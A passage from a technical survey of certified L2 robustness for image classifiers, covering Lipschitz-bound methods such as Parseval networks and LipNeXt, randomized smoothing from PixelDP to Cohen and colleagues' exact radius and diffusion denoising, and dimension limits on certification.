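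Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds overestimates the network's true constant unless the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the bounds is 4. An overestimate by a factor of 3 at each of eight layers would compound to a factor of 6,561. The product also doesn't account for neurons that output zero and block part of the perturbation, and it covers every possible input, including ones that look nothing like photographs.

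Szegedy and colleagues also warned that although small bounds rule out adversarial examples, large bounds do not imply that any exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training but did not test the idea.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep the constant of every hidden layer at 1 or below, so that the product could not grow with depth. If the rows of a weight matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, its largest singular value is 1. Ordinary training steps disturb this property, so they followed each one with a correction:

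W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which moves it towards 1 from either side. Residual networks needed a second change because they add a layer's input to its output, and the sum of two functions with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Parseval networks take a weighted average of the input and output instead.

The correction is approximate. Cisse and colleagues applied it once per training step, with β = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, and the singular values ended up close to 1 but not exactly 1. Small errors compound across layers, so if each of 28 layers has a largest singular value of 1.05, the product of those values is 3.9. They reported no certified radii.

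The constraint reduced clean accuracy only slightly or not at all. On CIFAR-10, a Parseval network classified 96.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.7% and 79.7%. On photographs of house numbers, the Parseval network was slightly worse, at 98.1% compared with 98.4%.

The evidence that Parseval networks are robust is weak because Cisse and colleagues tested them only with the one-step sign attack. They gave perturbation sizes as a signal-to-noise ratio, 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖r‖₂), where x is the image and r is the perturbation. At a ratio of 40, the perturbation is a hundredth as long as the image, or about 0.29 for an average CIFAR-10 image (less if they measured images after normalising the pixel values). At that ratio, accuracy was 81.8% for the Parseval network and 76.6% for the ordinary one. At a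 ratio of 33, or a length of about 0.65, the accuracies were 69.1% and 67.2%. Iterative attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to almost 0% at a budget of 0.5, so a test that leaves one with 67% at a similar length gives little information about the distance to its decision boundary.

### Bounds for one image at a time

A network may be steep in some places and nearly flat around a particular image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore bounded the slope only within a ball around the image. They also worked directly with the difference between two logits. Let c be the predicted class, and let Gⱼ(R) be the greatest length of ∇f_c − ∇fⱼ anywhere within a distance R of the image. The label cannot change within a radius of

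min( R, minⱼ (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / Gⱼ(R) ).

R can take any value, so the best guarantee comes from trying several. The guarantee cannot exceed R, but a larger ball may include steeper regions, which can reduce the guarantee. Suppose the margin is 3 and the greatest slope is 5 within a distance of 0.5 but 7.5 within 0.7. The first ball guarantees 0.5, its own radius, and the second guarantees 3/7.5 = 0.4. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere and the bound is exact. For the two-pixel classifier, the bound is 0.6 whichever way the logits are written.

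Hein and Andriushchenko tested networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. Their local guarantees were roughly 1.4 to 5 times as large as those from a global bound on MNIST, depending on the training method, and roughly 4 to 8 times as large on CIFAR-10. A global bound multiplies a factor for each layer. Because it was already this loose with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global bounds would be too coarse for deep networks. Their own method did not extend easily to deep networks, because the computation it needs grows rapidly with the number of layers.

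They also trained with a penalty on the average squared length of the differences between the logits' gradients at the training images. This penalty increased both the guaranteed radius and the distance at which their attack succeeded, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same.

### Training for a larger margin

Tsuzuku and colleagues returned to the global Lipschitz bound, L, but used it during training. Certifying an image at radius c requires a margin of at least √2 cL, so their method adds √2 cL to every logit except that of the correct class before computing the loss. The network can then achieve a low loss only by increasing the margin or reducing L. If c is too large, the network minimises the loss by giving every image the same logits, which makes it perfectly robust but unable to distinguish between classes.

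They first measured where the looseness came from, on a small, ordinarily trained network for 28 × 28 images. The product bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest found near each image, and DeepFool's distance was 1.82 times the radius this local slope implied. Together, these factors made the certified radius about 80 times smaller than the perturbation DeepFool needed. At least on this network, most of the looseness therefore came from multiplying the layers' bounds together, and considering each image separately would have helped little. The 39.9 may be too high, since a search can miss the steepest point.

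After training for the margin, the network had certified radii large enough to include perturbations that people could see. The method also handled batch normalisation, a rescaling of a layer's outputs that earlier calculations had left out.

Computing L at every training step requires a shortcut called power iteration, which passes a random vector back and forth through a layer until it points close to the direction the layer stretches most. The estimate approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed correcting for this in the final certificate or calculating the singular values exactly.

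Some later software also contained such errors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the code for GloRo, a 2021 method that also trains for a margin. The auditors built a network that the code certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius fooled the network on more images than that percentage allows.

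Convex relaxation follows the whole set of permitted perturbed images through the network and encloses the possible outputs in a convex shape, instead of multiplying layer constants. The image is certified if the correct class has the highest logit at every point in that shape. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter developed this method for L∞, but it was hard to apply to deep or wide networks. Their later paper with co-authors, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), used random projections to reduce the computation and also covers L2 perturbations.

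### Exact distances for very small networks

A solver can find the true minimum distance if the network is small enough. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a solver called Reluplex, which either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. A binary search on the distance then finds the minimum to within 0.001. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and was 97% accurate. Even so, for ten images with nine target classes each, Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 searches under L∞ and 6 under L1.

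Reluplex accepts linear equations and rectified linear neurons. An L∞ budget is easy to express because it only sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. An L1 budget needs absolute values, which Carlini and colleagues wrote as |x| = max(0, 2x) − x. This adds 784 neurons for an MNIST image and slows the search. An L2 budget limits a sum of squares, which no finite set of linear pieces can describe exactly. A solver like Reluplex would have to approximate the L2 ball or handle quadratic constraints.

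The L∞ results also give a lower bound on L2 distance, because a perturbation's L2 length is at least as large as its largest single change. On the 35 searches that finished for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, adversarial training raised the average minimum L∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165. The average minimum L2 distance for the adversarially trained network must therefore be at least 0.165, which is a weak guarantee because L2 attacks on MNIST usually need lengths of more than 1. The experiment does prove that adversarial training increased the average L∞ distance on these searches and did not merely defeat the attacks of the time, although the distance shrank in 7 of the 35 cases.

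### Layers that preserve length

A network with L kept at 1 gives a useful certificate only if its margin is also large. Rectified linear neurons make large margins difficult to achieve, since each neuron that outputs zero discards part of the signal. After several layers, the logits may change much more slowly than the bound of 1 permits, and the margins stay small.

In 2019, Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proposed an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. As Brau and colleagues explain, sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector they form. For example, a GroupSort network whose layers each have Lipschitz constant 1 can compute |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights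 (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x|. Rectified linear neurons would instead turn the first layer's output into one zero and one value of |x|/√2. The best final layer with constant 1 that treats positive and negative inputs alike then returns only |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that GroupSort networks with suitably constrained weights can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant. The proof uses the L∞ norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over directly to L2. It also shows only that such networks exist, not that training will find them or that they will certify many images. A 2025 proof showed that residual networks with rectified linear neurons and Lipschitz constant 1 can also approximate any single-output function with that constant.

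### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most later work uses 1-Lipschitz networks, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 apart from rounding errors. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The original budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are total L2 lengths of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Network | No perturbation | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
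| Cayley Large (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL Large (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet design, with synthetic images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, with synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

One reason for the improvement is that researchers replaced the approximate correction in Parseval networks with formulas that always produce a length-preserving matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ preserves length for any square matrix θ, so training can change θ freely. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the result is a rotation. BRONet instead builds its weights from reflections and applies them to convolutions through a Fourier transform.

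Loss functions improved too. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target and more to the rest. The choice of loss also affects how a network trades accuracy at one perturbation budget against accuracy at another. AOL has the best result at a budget of 0.42 among the networks trained without synthetic images, but the lowest accuracy on unaltered images in the table.

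Generated images made a larger difference at the largest budget, where they account for most of the gap between the two BRONet rows. According to Brau and colleagues, doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

LipNeXt's main contribution is its size. Earlier designs recomputed their length-preserving matrices throughout training, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt starts with such matrices and multiplies each by a small rotation at every step. Because the rotations are small, a few terms of a series usually approximate them well, and a full correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

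Hu and colleagues also removed the convolutions. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves length only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image, and flips its sign if the entry is −1. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with a length-preserving matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel and then reverses the mixing. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

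These changes allowed Hu and colleagues to train a network with two billion weights on ImageNet. It certified 41.2% of images at a budget of 0.14, with 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images. BRONet had reached 40.7% with 86 million weights, but it used synthetic images, which LipNeXt did not use here. The advantage was clearer at a budget of 1.0, where a second LipNeXt network certified 22.4%, against 14.2% for a much smaller earlier network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 41.0%, and the budget is a third of today's usual 3.0. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier without bounding its weights, is more often tested at this larger budget.

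On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is still far below the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network. That network scored 87.3% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt's best certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller budget of 0.42. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so part of the gap may come from the looseness of the certificate. Attacking LipNeXt at a budget of 0.42 would show how many of the remaining 44.2% of images an attacker can get misclassified.

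## Guarantees from added noise: randomized smoothing, from 2018

Lipschitz certificates are computed from a network's weights, so a large certified radius requires training that constrains those weights. Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier, however large its Lipschitz constant. It adds strong random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small adversarial perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

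Several earlier defences also added noise, but without a proof of robustness, and attackers defeated some of them by averaging gradients over the noise. In 2018, researchers began to calculate the radius within which a given amount of noise guarantees that no perturbation changes the prediction.

### PixelDP and differential privacy

The first such guarantee came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a theory of how to publish results computed from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. A randomised computation A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

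P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, not a perturbation budget and a perturbation. When both are small, changing one record hardly changes the distribution of outputs.

PixelDP, the defence that Lecuyer and colleagues built on this definition, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. For L2 robustness, the condition applies to any two images at most a distance L apart. The network's scores for each class lie between 0 and 1. Let s_A be the leading class's average score over the noise and s_B the runner-up's. An attacker who moves the image by at most L can lower the first to no less than (s_A − δ)/e^ε and raise the second to no more than e^ε s_B + δ. The label therefore cannot change if

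s_A > e^(2ε) s_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

For ε up to 1, Gaussian noise in the pixels provides the required privacy when its standard deviation is

σ = L √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 in training. With these values, certifying a radius of 0.1 requires noise of about σ = 0.25, and if there are only two classes, the leading one needs an average score above 0.90.

The guarantee holds for any computation on the noisy values, so the rest of the network can have any design. The noise can also be added after the first layer if that layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Lecuyer and colleagues enforced this with the correction from Parseval networks. For ImageNet, they placed a small autoencoder containing the noise in front of the existing Inception-v3 network and briefly retrained that network to work with the autoencoder.

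PixelDP produced the first certified accuracies for ImageNet. One network certified 59% of test images against perturbations shorter than 0.09, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 68.3%, down from 77.5% for the original network. A network with more noise certified 40% at 0.2. These budgets are much smaller than the 3.0 used today, but no other certified defence of the time worked on networks this large.

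### A tighter bound from information theory

The privacy inequality holds for any private computation, which makes it a blunt tool for Gaussian noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced it with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It has an adjustable order α. For two Gaussian distributions with the same σ, whose centres are a distance ‖r‖₂ apart, the divergence is

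α‖r‖₂² / (2σ²).

Running a classifier on samples from both distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. But to change the most common label, an attacker has to change the distribution of labels by a certain minimum. Li and colleagues showed that the cheapest change makes the two leading classes tie. If their original probabilities are pA and pB, this takes a divergence of at least

−log(1 − pA − pB + 2M), with M = (½(pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

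The certified radius is the largest ‖r‖₂ for which the first expression stays below the second, using the order α that gives the largest radius. In simulations, this radius was always larger than PixelDP's, and more than twice as large when pA was far above pB.

Li and colleagues also changed the training, penalising the network when its probabilities for a noisy copy differ from those for the original image. On CIFAR-10, they certified 65.6% of images at a budget of 0.14, with 80.5% accuracy on unaltered images. The best convex-relaxation networks from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* certified 58.7% and had 68.8% accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST at a budget of 1.58, convex relaxation certified more digits (74.6% compared with 69.0%) but was less accurate on unaltered digits (81.4% compared with 98.9%).

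### The exact radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that anyone can prove from pA and pB. They start from any base classifier f, which returns one label per image, and define the smoothed classifier g by

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + u) = c),

where u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value. Suppose f gives the noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least pA, and every other label with probability at most pB. Then g returns A for every image within an L2 distance of

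R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(2.33) is about 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof is easiest with two classes. An attacker who moves the image by r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, without changing its shape. The proof assumes nothing about f except that it labels a share pA of the original cloud as A. The next step is to find the classifier with this property that labels the smallest share of the shifted cloud as A.

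The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies this worst case. The classifier should use the label A for the points that are rarest in the second cloud relative to the first. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

exp(r·z/σ² + a constant),

which changes only along the direction of r. The worst-case region for A is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and this boundary is perpendicular to r. To contain a share pA of the first cloud, the half-space must extend a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud ‖r‖₂ closer to the boundary, so the share of votes for A falls to

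Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖r‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖r‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two classes, the worst-case classifier also assigns the runner-up a half-space on the far side, and the runner-up's share grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖r‖₂/σ). The top two classes' shares are equal when ‖r‖₂ = R.

The half-space classifier also shows that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R. It has exactly these probabilities, and a perturbation only slightly longer than R can change its smoothed label.

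With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or 1.16. From the same numbers, Li and colleagues' formula gives 0.95 and PixelDP's gives 0.28. If pB stays equal to 1 − pA, raising pA to 0.999 increases the exact radius to 1.55, and lowering it to 0.9 reduces the radius to 0.64.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. In the two-pixel example from earlier sections, the input is 0.6 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the classifier gives the original label to Φ(0.6/0.5), or 88.5%, of the noisy copies, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Smoothing does not change this classifier's labels.

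For other classifiers, the formula can give a radius far smaller than the true distance. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and outputs B within 0.613 of x and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, A gets 54% of the votes at x, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving the input in either direction makes the noise less likely to land in the B region and gives A more votes, so no perturbation changes the smoothed label.

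The theorem also connects smoothing to Lipschitz certificates. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a second proof of it by showing that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a class's share of the votes, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This bound comes from the noise alone and holds for any base network weights.

### Estimating the radius by sampling

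For a deep network, nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on pA, with at most a probability α = 0.001 that the true value is lower.
4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

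The last step assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single other class. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, because the runner-up class usually gets most of those votes.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, p is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, the uncertainty then reduces the radius only from 1.16 to 1.14. It matters more when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all n copies agree, the bound is only

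p = α^(1/n),

which is 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The radius can therefore never exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every possible image the same label. Certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ about 24 million.

Classifying an image takes fewer noisy copies than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues compare the votes for the two leading classes and abstain if chance could plausibly explain the difference. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes divided between two classes, the leader needs at least 67. With 100 copies per image, an ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of test images and labelled 65% correctly. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1% and labelled 69% correctly.

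The certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, which users can only estimate from a finite number of votes. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so the classifier abstains much of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of the theorem could certify a minimum lead instead of a bare majority.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

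The base classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise in a 224 × 224 photograph has a typical L2 norm of 194, about the same as the average L2 norm of an ImageNet image. Lecuyer and colleagues found that networks trained only on ordinary photographs had almost no certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base network on images with added noise, and got the best results when they used the same σ in training and certification.

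They certified 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 as the base network. The columns give the L2 budget.

| σ | No perturbation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

For CIFAR-10, they used a 110-layer network and the full test set.

| σ | No perturbation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
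|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the cap of 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. They don't measure how many of these images an attacker could get misclassified. More noise makes larger radii possible, but it lowers accuracy at small ones.

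Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this, which lowers the certified accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5 from 49% to about 48%. Because the test set has only 500 images, this figure also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing with the 110-layer network beat convex relaxation at every radius. A fairer comparison used the same small architecture for both methods, and smoothing still did better at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to convex relaxation restricting the weights so heavily that many become zero.

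### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

Noise training teaches the base network to recognise noisy copies of the original image, but an attacker chooses where the cloud of copies is centred. Salman and colleagues therefore trained on noisy copies of adversarial examples, made by attacking the smoothed classifier. If F(x) is the probability that the base network assigns to the correct class, their attack searches the L2 ball for the perturbation r that maximises

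−log E[F(x + r + u)],

where E is the average over the noise u. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that averages the cross-entropy instead, E[−log F(x + r + u)], and it had worked poorly.

An example shows why the order of the logarithm and the average matters. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.98 for one noisy copy and 0.02 for another. If the attacker lowers the second probability to 0.0002, the average cross-entropy rises by 2.3, even though the base network already misclassified that copy. Salman and colleagues' loss rises by only 0.02, because the average probability hardly changes. To increase their loss much more, the attacker has to lower the probability for the other copy.

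They estimated the average from one to eight noisy copies of each training image and used either PGD or DDN for the attack. They then certified the trained network with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, unchanged. A weak attack during training could therefore make the network less robust but could not invalidate the certificates.

| Dataset and L2 budget | Noise training | Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier |
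|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 9% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Each figure comes from the best network for that budget, so no single network achieved all the figures in a column. Adding the unlabelled images from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* raised the CIFAR-10 result at a budget of 0.5 to 63%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than training against attacks on the smoothed classifier. Accuracy on unaltered images sometimes fell slightly.

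### Removing the noise before classification

Another approach is to leave the classifier alone and clean the noisy copies first. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can consist of a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier:

f(x + u) = classify(denoise(x + u)).

Several defences discussed earlier also cleaned the image, and adaptive attacks defeated them. A certificate for this combination depends only on the final votes, so it holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks that target the denoiser.

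The first denoisers were networks trained for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and gradually removing it, and are trained on images with added Gaussian noise, the same kind that smoothing uses. Carlini and colleagues combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without retraining either one. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 41% for earlier denoisers. Part of the gain may come from using a more accurate classifier.

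Later papers try to correct the denoiser's errors. *DiffSmooth* (2023) smooths the classifier's predictions again around each denoised image, which takes less computation than running the diffusion model more often. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the errors to diffusion models misestimating how much noise an image contains, which makes the denoised images differ systematically from the classifier's training images. Training the classifier to withstand the worst errors in the noise estimate gave the highest L2 certified accuracy reported at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

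*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses diffusion models, and aims to let the noise level σ vary between images. This would help because low noise suits small radii and high noise suits large ones. But the proof above assumes that the attacked image receives the same noise level as the original. If σ depends on the image, an attacker may be able to influence it, so the certificate has to cover the choice of σ too.

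On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than the Lipschitz methods of the previous section. Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of images at a budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt certified 41.2% at the much smaller budget of 0.14. At a budget of 1.0, even the smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 certified 37%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt.

### Computation and the chance of error

Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, object that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, all 50,000 test images would have taken about 64 days, which helps explain why Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them.

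Measuring certified accuracy accounts for much of this computation. Classifying a photograph with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but a user who needs a certificate for each new image has to run the full computation every time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. The method treats the network as linear near the image, works out how the noise spreads through it, and approximates the resulting distribution of class probabilities. The paper reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

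Hu and colleagues also argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more noisy copies. The formula for the cap suggests that the increase would be modest. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. No finite number of copies eliminates the risk, though, and Lecuyer and colleagues point out that an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same image many times. A correctly computed Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error, although the GloRo audit showed that the software used to compute it can still be wrong.

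The loss of accuracy at high σ is harder to avoid. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 67% to 44%, because noise hides the details that distinguish classes. Better denoisers can recover some of these details, but not those that the noise has destroyed.

Higher-resolution images allow larger certified radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that if a photograph has twice as many pixels along each side, a classifier can average each 2 × 2 block, which halves the noise. It can therefore use twice the σ and certify twice the radius with the same accuracy. The permitted change per value stays the same, because changing every value by a given amount produces twice the L2 length in the larger image.

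### The dimension barrier for other norms

An L2 certificate also gives an L∞ certificate, because in d dimensions an L∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an L2 ball of radius ε√d. Salman and colleagues used this to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ budget of 2/255, which requires an L2 radius of 0.435. This was the best L∞ result at that budget at the time.

The conversion requires more noise for larger budgets and images. Covering an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 photograph takes an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if 99% of the noisy copies kept their label, σ would have to be 5.2, more than five times the difference between black and white, and the noise would hide almost all of the picture.

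Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, showed that a different kind of noise cannot solve the problem. They proved that, for large d, smoothing cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an Lp radius of the order of

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

For p = 2, this expression is 1 whatever the dimension. As p goes to infinity, it approaches 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet, or about 4.6 and 0.7 brightness steps. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these numbers show how the limit shrinks with dimension, not the exact maximum budgets. Converting an L2 certificate to an L∞ one loses the same factor of √d, so no smoothing method can scale better with dimension than this conversion.

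The proof uses cotype, a property of a norm that describes how the lengths of random sums of vectors grow. The proof covers every noise distribution, even one that changes from image to image. Other researchers obtained related results in the same year, but Yang and colleagues note that one concerned only the size of the noise and another only certain classes of distribution. Their own theorem applies only to methods that use nothing except the probabilities of the labels under noise. A method that also used the network's weights or gradients could in principle certify larger L∞ radii.

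### Certified and measured accuracy at the same budget

At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 63% of images using extra training data. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scored 87.3% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The first figure is a lower bound on one network's robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound on another's, so the 24-point gap does not measure the difference in their robustness. The adversarially trained network also came years later, so some of the gap probably reflects progress in architectures and training data.

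Measuring both figures on the same network removes these differences. Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks from Cohen and colleagues' paper. With one noisy copy per gradient estimate, the attack did worse than an ordinary attack on the base network. Raising the number of copies to 128 brought measured accuracy closer to certified accuracy, so weak attacks had caused part of the gap. Using more than 128 made no noticeable difference. The rest of the gap could come from the certificate, which allows for the worst possible base classifier, or from a weakness that all these gradient attacks share.

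PixelDP's ImageNet network certified 59% of images at a radius of 0.09, yet it kept more than 60% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack at 0.5. PixelDP's loose proof could account for most of that difference, since the exact radius is about four times PixelDP's for pA = 0.99. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap in their own results and suggested that either their bound was loose or stronger attacks were still to come. Cohen and colleagues' theorem confirmed that the bound was loose, but it does not rule out stronger attacks.

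If one network's certified accuracy exceeds another's accuracy under attack, the first network is more robust. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained smoothed networks were higher than the accuracies they measured when attacking the earlier smoothed networks. Adversarial training had therefore made the smoothed classifiers more robust, apart from the small chance of false certificates.

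On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues' smoothed network from 2019 certified 17% of images at a budget of 3.5, so it certifies at least 17% at 3.0, today's standard budget. The ImageNet classifier that Scionis and colleagues attacked in 2026 had a robust accuracy of at most 15.5% at 3.0. The smoothed network may be more robust at that budget, but Salman and colleagues tested only 500 images, so the difference of 1.5 points is within the sampling error.

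## Theoretical and perceptual limits on L2 robustness, from 2018

Attacks and certificates measure the robustness of one classifier at a time. From 2018, several groups looked for limits that apply to every classifier. One possible limit is geometric, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even very rare errors may have to lie close to most images. Another is that a large enough perturbation changes an image's true class.

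### Rare errors in many dimensions

The geometric argument rests on concentration of measure, the tendency of a high-dimensional shape to have almost all its volume close to any surface that cuts it in half. On a three-dimensional globe of radius 1, the edge of a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface lies 0.98 above the plane of the equator. In 500 dimensions, the edge of a 1% cap lies only 0.10 above that plane. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

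A typical point is therefore about 0.10 from the cap. By an isoperimetric inequality, no other set of the same size is farther from the rest of the sphere on average. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the sphere, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error can't be much more than 0.10, wherever the errors are.

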